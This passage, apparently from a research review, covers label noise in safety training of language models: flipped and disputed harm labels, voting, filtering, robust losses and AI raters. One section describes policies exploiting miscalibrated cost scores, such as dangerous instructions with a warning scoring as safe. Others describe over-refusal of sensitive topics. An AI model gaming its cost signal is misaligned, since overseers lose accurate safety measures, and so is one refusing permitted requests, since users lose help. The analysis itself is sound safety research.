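Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied whether this kind of noise limits what training can achieve. In their theory, a policy picks responses using $M$ noisy comparisons, and a budget $K$ limits how far it can move from the starting policy. $K$ is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and a fraction $r$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the improvement is at most

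$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2rM)\}}$$

This ceiling is the same whether raters always pick the better response or follow the Bradley-Terry model and often reverse close pairs. Noise reduces the improvement the researchers can guarantee, but only by a constant factor, which disappears as the data and the budget grow. Their proof scores each response by how often raters preferred it in comparisons. Over many comparisons the reversals cancel out, so the top-scoring response is almost as good as the best one available.

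The result concerns rewards, which only need to rank responses. A cost model also needs a zero point, and the theory doesn't cover errors in the labels that set it. The reversals also wouldn't cancel out if most raters misjudged the same responses.

### What happened when researchers corrupted the labels?

In the same paper, Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with language models. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, so they could compare the trained models' scores with a known standard. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, formed up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained much smaller reward models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on the results. The predicted relationship between data and improvement explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it held when they generated noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry model. Those labels have most of their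 errors on close pairs, as disputes between human raters presumably do, but the noise comes from a formula and not from people.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on comparisons that people had rated on a seven-point scale, from −3 (the first response is much worse) to +3 (much better). In one test, they replaced a share of the ratings with ones drawn uniformly at random, then measured how often the trained model ranked clean pairs correctly on the safety sections of two benchmarks.

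| Ratings replaced | Preferences reversed | RewardBench safety | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 89.7% | 87.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0% | 39.8% |

The values in the second column follow from the rating scale. A random draw lands on the opposite side of zero three times in seven, so replacing half the ratings reverses only about 21% of the preferences and turns another 7% into ties. At that point, the model's safety accuracy had fallen by only two to five percentage points, while its reasoning accuracy on RewardBench had fallen from 80.4% to 61.9%. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal that survives corruption.

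In a second test, the researchers moved selected ratings up or down by one level. Even when they shifted every rating, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, against 84.3% with clean labels. They credit the model's learned thresholds, the cut-offs it uses to separate one rating level from the next. The change is also mild, because a one-level shift never reverses a preference. It can only strengthen or weaken it, turn a slight preference into a tie, or turn a tie into a slight preference.

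Despite the high accuracies, these results are limited evidence about cost models, because the training data contained general judgements of quality rather than harm labels. The benchmarks also check only whether the model puts two responses in the right order, so a model whose scores had all shrunk by half would get the same accuracy.

Li and colleagues measured the scores themselves, though for simulated robots and cars. They flipped 0%, 5%, 10% or 30% of the preference labels and compared the costs their models learned with the true costs. They used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of costs would have to shift to match another, so lower is better. The distance depends on the task's scale, so the robot and driving figures aren't comparable. The "standard" model uses the Safe RLHF loss. The other model adds a "dead zone", a margin that pushes the costs of unsafe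 examples well above zero.

| Labels flipped | Robot, standard | Robot, dead zone | Driving, standard | Driving, dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.7 | 16.8 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 53.4 | 24.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 60.1 | 36.8 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 79.6 | 82.8 | 10.2 | 9.4 |

With 10% of the labels flipped, the standard model's distance grew by about 40% on the robot task and 20% on the driving task. The researchers think the effect was smaller for driving because roads have firm boundaries such as lane lines, while the robot moves in open space. Judging a chatbot's answer is probably more like moving in open space, though the analogy is loose. The researchers don't say which comparisons they flipped, and they report the learned costs but not the behaviour of policies trained on them.

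In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the safety preferences in a Peking University dataset of 30,000 examples. They trained language models on the altered data using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward or cost model, and tested them on clean data. Ordinary DPO performed markedly worse as the share of flipped preferences rose, and variants designed for noisy data also performed worse under heavy noise.

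The version that held up best at every flip rate took its training signal from an outside cost model, which the Peking University group had released after its first round. Yang and colleagues point out that this signal did not depend on the corrupted labels. The result is therefore evidence that a cost model fitted to cleaner labels can protect a policy from corrupted ones, but not that a cost model still works when its own labels are flipped.

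All of these experiments corrupt comparisons, not the harmful-or-safe labels that set the zero point. Errors in those labels could do damage that would not show up in any of these accuracy scores. Only Aouad and colleagues explicitly made the noise heavier on close calls.

### Can the policy exploit wrong scores?

Training pushes the policy towards responses with low costs, and some responses have low costs only because the cost model is wrong. Suppose the true harm of a policy's responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lowest-scoring of 16 responses would appear about 2.0 points safer than average but really be about 1.6 points safer. If the error varied as much as the true harm, half of the apparent improvement would be false.

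Random label flips are not an obvious source of exploitable errors. In any group with plenty of labels, they shrink all the scores by a similar amount, so no particular response looks unusually safe. Flips can matter more where labels are scarce, because a few wrong ones may decide a score. Consistent mistakes are easier to exploit because more labels don't average them out. If 60% of raters accept dangerous instructions that come with a warning, these responses have an ideal score of −0.4, on the safe side of zero. With accurate labels they would score around +3.9, while a plain refusal scores about −3.9. Moving from the refusal to the instructions should therefore add 7.8 to the cost, but it adds only 3.5. The extra reward for the more useful answer can then be less than half as large and still make the switch worthwhile.

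Li and colleagues show that a misjudged cost can lead a policy to exceed its safety limit even when the labels are clean. In one robot task, the average true cost was supposed to stay below 20. The policy trained with the standard cost model had a learned cost of 0.12, close to its limit of zero, but a true cost of 26.97. On another task, with a limit of 40, the standard cost model classified behaviour more accurately than the dead-zone version (82% against 80%), yet its policy had a true cost of 50.78, compared with 37.51 for the other policy. The researchers attribute this to the distribution of the learned costs. A few accidents in these tasks are extremely costly, and the standard model scored them closer to ordinary failures, which lowered the average.

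Classification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy will be safe. The robot results don't show that label noise causes the same failure in language models. But randomly flipped labels also limit how high the cost model's scores can go, so they could plausibly bring the scores for severe harm closer to those for mild harm.

Safe RLHF has one restraint that does not depend on the labels, a penalty on the policy for moving away from the model it started the round with. The weight on this penalty was the same in all three rounds, and after the training method rescales the reward and the cost, it does not change however large the multiplier grows. But each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the policy can drift further from the original model every time.

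Based on their theory, Aouad and colleagues recommend that the divergence budget, which limits how far training moves the policy, grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Ten times as much data would then support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. Beyond the budget, the policy's score may improve without the policy getting better. Their recommendation covers reward models, and a cost model with a shifted zero point could push the policy in the wrong direction well within the budget.

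### Does over-refusal follow?

Noisy labels can also push a policy towards refusing harmless requests. If raters wrongly flag 30% of safe answers on a sensitive subject and miss 5% of the harmful ones, the cost model assigns a cost of zero to a group of answers when only 31% of them are harmful. An ordinary answer in a group that is 60% safe then counts as harmful, and the policy can lower its cost by refusing to discuss the subject. If the policy cannot meet the cost limit, the effect is broader, because the rising multiplier reduces the weight on helpfulness for every prompt.

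The clearest example of excess caution again comes from robots. Li and colleagues tested an older method that learned costs from short segments of behaviour and greatly overestimated them. On the task with a cost limit of 40, its policy had a true cost of 4.26 but a learned cost of about 78. The policy scored −2.01, compared with 8.96 for one trained on the true costs, because the robot stayed safe by hardly attempting the task. The method caused the overestimate, not noisy labels, so the example shows only the effect of inflated costs.

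The published Safe RLHF results don't suggest a runaway multiplier. Human judges rated Beaver-v3's helpfulness 364 Elo points above Alpaca-7B's, and the third round, with its limit of −3, mostly improved helpfulness. A policy that had learned to refuse everything would not have done so well. But the multiplier values that Dai and colleagues show during training are from the first round, when the limit was zero and a shrunken scale would have mattered least. Overall helpfulness scores can also rise while the model becomes more reluctant to answer on a few sensitive subjects.

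The label-flipping experiment on language models can't settle this because it measures only safety. Yang and colleagues report attack success rates, meaning how often a model gives an unsafe answer, and a win rate that is higher for safer models. With clean labels, the best versions of the three larger models had attack success rates of 0% to 3% on the dataset's own test prompts, but a model that refused every request would also score 0%.

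## What can developers do with disputed labels?

The simplest remedy for a disputed label is to ask more people and take the majority vote. If each rater is right with probability $q$ and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

Developers can take the majority label of three raters. This raises accuracy from 95% to 99.3% when each rater is right 95% of the time, and from 70% to 78.4% when each is right 70% of the time. At 50% it changes nothing, and below 50% it lowers accuracy. If only 40% of raters read a rule correctly, the majority of three gets it right 35% of the time. Hard outputs also need many more raters, since it takes 15 who are each right 70% of the time to match one who is right 95% of the time.

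### Which outputs deserve more ratings?

In the late round of the two-round example, 9,500 of the 10,000 outputs are plainly safe, so if every output were rated three times, most of the budget would go to easy cases. A developer could instead have one rater label everything and send only the 488 flagged outputs to two more raters.

| Outputs labelled harmful | One rating each | Three ratings each | Two more on flagged outputs |
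|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful (of 100) | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Borderline (of 400) | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| Plainly safe (of 9,500) | 190 | 11 | 8 |
| Ratings needed | 10,000 | 30,000 | 10,976 |

Having two more raters check each flagged output removes nearly all the mistaken flags and requires about a tenth more ratings than a single pass. Both extra raters confirm about 144 of the flags, and both reject about 233. They split on the remaining 111, about 100 of which are borderline. Developers can send these 111 to experts, who would read about 1% of the sample.

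This scheme can't recover harm that the first rater missed. If raters missed 30 of 100 plainly harmful outputs because an opening warning reassured them, those 30 would be among more than 9,500 unflagged outputs, and re-rating 500 of the unflagged outputs would find only one or two of them on average. A developer could re-rate the unflagged outputs that the cost model scores as harmful, but a cost model trained on the same raters' labels may miss the same outputs.

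Expert time is also limited. While building PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues found that their quality inspectors had become the main bottleneck. The team was hard to expand because each inspector needed frequent contact with the researchers, so they made GPT-4 the first inspector. Experts may also disagree with each other, as the three psychiatrists did.

Majority voting also spreads out the cost model's scores, so the same limit on average cost can permit more harm even though the labels are better. In the two-round example, a single rater flags a plainly safe output 2% of the time, which gives an ideal score of −3.9. A majority of three flags it about 0.1% of the time, which gives −6.7. Scores for plainly harmful outputs rise in the same way. Under a limit of −3 on the average cost, a policy whose responses are all plainly harmful or plainly safe could give harmful responses 11% of the time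 with single labels and 28% with majority labels. The ranking term and the penalty on large scores would change these figures, but a developer who starts taking majority votes between rounds should reset the limit.

### Should developers discard close calls?

Meta discarded near-ties for Llama 3, and a developer could do the same with harm labels that raters disagree on. The remaining data is cleaner but smaller. In MultiPref, a dataset of general chat comparisons, 26% of the annotations are ties, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

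Several experiments favour filtering. Diwan and colleagues kept only pairs whose two responses a reference model scored far apart, and raised one Llama model's score on a ten-point chat benchmark by 0.40 with 31% of the data. For Mistral 7B, however, the best result came from keeping 70% of the data, and keeping 48% improved the score by only 0.01. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) dropped the pairs on which a reward model disagreed with the recorded preference, and the trained models improved on almost all benchmarks. The dropped labels might have been mistakes, close calls or minority opinions.

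*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends considering filtering out ambiguous comparisons, but its evidence only partly supports this. In a simulation, reward models trained on more ambiguous comparisons made worse choices than models trained on the same number of clearer ones. Filtering also shrinks the dataset, and the simulation didn't test whether a small clear dataset beats a large mixed one.

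None of these experiments used harm labels, and nobody seems to have tested whether filtering makes a cost model better or worse on borderline outputs. The main objection to filtering is that those outputs provide much of what a model can still learn in later rounds. Comparisons between nearly equal responses also carry information about how much the responses differ, if raters' choices depend on the size of the difference.

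Developers lose little information about harm by dropping close rankings in a late round, because most of these compare two harmless responses. Dropping disputed harm labels loses more, because it removes most of the borderline cases. Suppose three raters each label 400 borderline outputs, and each rater is equally likely to call an output harmful or safe. If the developer keeps only the outputs on which all three agree, about 100 remain, about half labelled harmful and half safe by chance.

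Keeping only unanimous labels also makes the cost model overconfident. If 70% of raters would flag a certain kind of response, three raters all flag it 34.3% of the time and all pass it 2.7% of the time. About 93% of the remaining labels are therefore "harmful", and the ideal score rises from 0.85 to 2.54. In general, this filter multiplies the ideal score by $n$ when each panel has $n$ raters.

### Severity levels and "unsure" buttons

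A developer can let raters label a disputed output more precisely instead of discarding it. PKU-SafeRLHF has three levels of severity. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm requires a government or professional agency to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. Among the unsafe question-and-answer pairs, 13.5% are minor, 72.5% moderate and 14% severe.

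These severity levels could tell a developer whether the remaining failures are getting milder. But a classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on them found only 47% of the minor cases, and 52% of the cases it labeled minor were minor. Its F1 score was 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate and 0.67 for severe. Rarity may explain part of the gap, but the classifier did much better on severe harm, which is about as rare as minor harm. If failures in later rounds are mostly minor, they fall in the category that was hardest for the classifier to learn.

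Severity is also different from uncertainty about whether a response is harmful. Raters can agree that a rude remark is a minor harm but split over whether a vague answer about a pathogen is severe or safe. The published loss for the group's cost model still uses a harmful or safe label for each response, and the group used the severity levels in the separate classifier.

Graded ratings did help check the cost model's zero point. Ji and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of question-and-answer pairs, with grades of 3 or lower meaning unsafe, and compared the grades with the cost model's scores. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, matching the line people had drawn between unsafe and safe. A developer could repeat this check every round with a few hundred outputs.

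An "unsure" button lets raters report doubt, but they then have to decide how much doubt is enough to use it. *SoliReward* (2025), a study of models that score generated videos, makes this point about "tie" options, which need a standard for neutrality that is hard to define. Adding the button may therefore shift raters' disagreement from what counts as harmful to what counts as unsure.

The PKU-SafeRLHF platform gave raters a withdraw button for items that were highly subjective or beyond their knowledge. This is a reasonable way to avoid careless guesses, but it can also remove disputed items before anyone counts them. Developers should therefore publish the number of withdrawals in each round.

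### Training on the share of raters who flagged an output

A developer who has several labels per output can train the cost model on the share of raters who flagged a response instead of on a single harmful-or-safe label. If one of three raters flags a response, the ideal score is about −0.7, while a majority vote would label the response safe. Developers need no new method to use vote shares, because treating each rater's label as a separate training example gives the same average loss.

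The evidence for preserving disagreement comes mainly from general chat data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers attribute most of these splits to taste or to vague prompts. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref splits, and errors in the responses in 14%. In 20%, raters disagreed about two refusals of the same request.

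Reward models trained on majority votes scored the two responses in a pair nearly as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, one model's gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 points when they strongly preferred opposite responses. Training on every individual label narrowed the gaps overall but did not make the models better at distinguishing disputed pairs from agreed ones.

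When two responses get the same score, raters may all find them equal, or half may strongly prefer each one. A single score can't distinguish these cases well, so Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict an average and a variance for each response. A divisive response then gets a wide spread of possible rewards. They fitted the model to all the raters' answers, including ties and slight preferences.

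The new model predicted which response a rater preferred as well as a standard one did (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref), and it was better at finding disputed pairs. Given one disputed pair and one agreed pair, it picked out the disputed one about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. A related model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer who used such a model to select outputs for experts would still send many of the wrong ones.

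Newer work also keeps disagreement but differs in what it discards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each response, then discards pairs whose votes split evenly, which are the most disputed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a narrower filter that removes only labels that contradict the recorded preference. If one rater calls two responses good and normal and another calls them good and bad, both raters' labels stay because both prefer the first response.

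Vote shares are useful to developers who want to predict how people will react, but less useful to those enforcing written rules, because a cost model can't distinguish a misread rule from a real difference of opinion.

### Losses that correct for flipped labels

Another approach accepts that some labels are wrong and changes the training loss to compensate. Robust DPO, a method by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, does this for direct preference optimization. Let $z$ measure how strongly the policy has come to favour the response that the rater chose over the other one, relative to the model it started from. Ordinary DPO uses the loss $\ell(z) = -\ln\sigma(z)$. If each preference flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the corrected loss is

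$$\tilde\ell(z) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ gives the recorded preference a weight of 1.125 and subtracts 0.125 times the loss for the opposite preference. On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of the flips. A label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, which contributes $\tilde\ell(z)$, and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, which contributes $\tilde\ell(-z)$. In the probability-weighted sum, the $\ell(-z)$ terms cancel and exactly $\ell(z)$ remains.

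The cancellation works only if the developer knows $\varepsilon$. Some shrinkage remains if the assumed rate is too low, and the loss can have no minimum if it is too high. For example, a developer might apply the same correction to harm labels and assume a flip rate of 5% when raters flag plainly safe outputs only 2% of the time. The corrected harm rate for these outputs is then −3.3%, and the loss keeps falling as their score goes to minus infinity.

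Developers need two error rates for harm labels, how often raters flag harmless outputs and how often they miss harmful ones. Developers can estimate both by carefully adjudicating a sample, but 500 random outputs from the late round would contain only about five plainly harmful ones, far too few to estimate how often raters miss harm.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, tested a method that doesn't need the flip rate. A loss is symmetric if $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ always equals the same constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^z)$. With a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, its average becomes

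$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

For any flip rate $\varepsilon$ below 50%, this loss equals the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The same model therefore minimises both losses, so the developer doesn't need to estimate $\varepsilon$.

The researchers flipped up to 40% of the preferences in two datasets and trained a small Llama model on each. They gave robust DPO the true flip rate. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference answers.

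| Win rate | Anthropic data, no flips | Anthropic data, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even with information that a developer would rarely have. The sigmoid loss did better, and its lead grew as the noise increased. But it also led on clean labels, so only part of its advantage comes from tolerating flipped labels. In a simpler test, the researchers trained models to pick the larger of two handwritten digits. Flipping 40% of the labels cut accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the ordinary loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss.

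Symmetric losses cause problems in a cost model. Nishimori and colleagues point out that they preserve the order of the responses but don't recover the exact size of the rewards. For harm labels, the sigmoid loss on its own would push a group of responses to an extreme positive score whether raters flagged it 55% or 99% of the time. A limit of −3 on the average cost would then mean very little.

The second difficulty is one-sided errors. Nishimori and colleagues prove that these do no extra damage in comparisons, because swapping the two responses reverses the label and so spreads the errors evenly over both directions. A harm label covers only one response, so its errors can't be balanced this way. If raters miss harm more often than they wrongly flag it, the imbalance remains and shifts the zero point.

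### When mistakes cluster on borderline outputs

Both methods assume that every label is equally likely to flip. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since raters are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones. The assumption also fails in safety training, where mistakes should be most common on outputs near the boundary between harmful and harmless.

If a developer corrects every label using the average flip rate, borderline labels are corrected too little and clear ones too much. Suppose raters label every clear case correctly but flip 30% of the labels on borderline ones, which make up 4% of outputs. The average flip rate is then 1.2%. Raters would flag 70% of a group of borderline outputs that are all harmful under the rules, and the correction would raise that figure to only 70.5%. In a group of clear cases where raters correctly flag 1% of outputs,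 the correction would push the estimated share of harmful outputs below zero.

A symmetric loss works better, because the majority label on each output is still right. However, a flip rate of $\varepsilon$ scales an output's weight by $1-2\varepsilon$. At a flip rate of 30% this factor is 0.4, so a borderline output counts for less than half as much as a clear one. A model that can't fit everything will fit the clear cases first. When most raters misread a rule, the flip rate exceeds 50% and the symmetric loss trains the model to follow the misreading.

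Shared misreadings may be common in difficult tasks. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, argue that errors by overstretched supervisors tend to be systematic, so filtering and robust losses may not fix them. They simulated such supervisors with small language models and with people working under time limits. The supervisors wrote example answers for a larger model to imitate, then compared pairs of its responses for DPO. Imitating the examples still helped, but DPO added little or nothing. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO needed a strong penalty to stop the model from exploiting errors, and that penalty also prevented useful changes.

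Their alternative uses the comparisons to repair the training data. A supervisor compares each example answer with one the model has written, and the researchers keep the better answer and retrain the model on the resulting dataset. This worked better than DPO on maths, coding and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe requests. The method doesn't transfer directly to a cost model, which learns from judgements instead of example answers, and it still relies on the same unreliable supervisor to choose the replacements. But the result supports spending some of the budget on correcting old labels, which developers also have to do after a rule change.

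### Constraints with a safety margin

If the cost estimates are uncertain, a developer can require the policy to meet the limit by a margin. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents a method that aims for this kind of guarantee. In the simplest form, the developer scores a fresh sample of responses and compares an upper confidence bound on their average cost, instead of the average itself, with the limit. With 500 responses from the late round, the average ideal score is −3.66 and the one-sided 95% bound is about −3.58, so the policy passes a limit of −3.

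The bound is tight because it covers only sampling error, not errors in the cost model. If raters accepted dangerous instructions that came with a warning, the scores for those responses would be too low in every sample, and a larger sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Haroon and Fleming's test for robot recordings had the same weakness.

A developer could also train several cost models on different random subsets of the labels and treat disagreement among the models as uncertainty. This would show which kinds of response have few labels, but it would show much less about which kinds raters dispute. If raters split evenly over a common kind of response, every model will learn a score near zero, so the models will agree.

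A model like the one Zhang and colleagues trained is better suited to disputed labels, since it predicts how widely raters differ. The developer could then add a penalty to the cost of divisive responses. With a penalty of 2, the average cost in the late round would rise by only 0.08, because 4% of outputs are borderline. The effect on individual choices would be larger, since at a multiplier of 1, a borderline response would need 2 more units of reward to offset the penalty.

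Such a penalty leads to over-refusal. Raters disagree more about questions on drugs, sex or politics than about questions on cooking, so the policy would learn to avoid those sensitive topics even when most people want an answer. A large penalty effectively lets a strict minority decide what the model refuses. That may be reasonable for instructions that could kill people, but it is hard to defend for jokes.

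### AI raters working from written rules

AI raters can apply the same written rules to every output without tiring, and developers already use them widely. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues used GPT-4 to support human raters. GPT-4 labelled each item and explained its reasoning, and the human raters saw both the label and the explanation before they decided. The researchers kept people involved because most models refused to answer when given sensitive material. They say the combination made the labels much more consistent than those in BeaverTails.

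Some of that consistency may come from raters copying GPT-4's suggestions. Two people working alone might disagree half the time on a borderline output. If each simply accepts GPT-4's label half the time, they disagree 37.5% of the time, and if each accepts it 80% of the time, they disagree 18% of the time. Agreement rises even though nobody understands the rule better. GPT-4 was also the first inspector, and a batch went on to the human inspectors only if at least 80% of a sample passed, which would favour raters who followed its suggestions.

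A single AI rater can be a better guide to overall opinion on safety than a single person, though the clearest comparison uses older models. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 112 people. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of people who called a conversation unsafe, which was higher than for 81% of the individual raters. The newer GPT-4o was only about average.

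GPT-4 differed from people in regular ways. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people rated unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given a harmless-sounding reply to a request for medical, legal, financial or personal advice. It rated another 21 conversations unsafe that most people rated safe, usually because it objected when the chatbot made a biased remark or failed to condemn one. Differences like these would move a cost model's zero point on particular subjects, and collecting more labels from the same AI rater wouldn't remove them. The original guidelines were not fully public, so GPT-4 may have worked from slightly different rules. It also couldn't predict which demographic groups would find a conversation more unsafe.

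AI raters can also hide disputes. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge pairs of responses from MultiPref, it named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. In disputed pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, it preferred the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaced human raters with this judge would see fewer disputes and get a trained model that refused less often, without having chosen either result.

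More recent results suggest that agreement between strong models is a useful signal. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to check existing preference labels, keeping a label if both models agreed with it and reversing it if both disagreed. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With one older and weaker reward model, the figures were 69% and 57%, so its reversals were little better than chance. These labels covered general preferences, and agreement may be lower on harm. In the stress test of OpenAI's model spec, for example, the three judges often disagreed although they had the same rules.

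These results favour using several AI raters from different developers and having people label the outputs they disagree on. The AI raters would handle the thousands of plainly safe outputs in a late round, where human slips produce many mistaken flags. People would also need to label a random sample of the outputs the AI raters agree on, because models that misapply a rule in the same way will agree on the wrong label.
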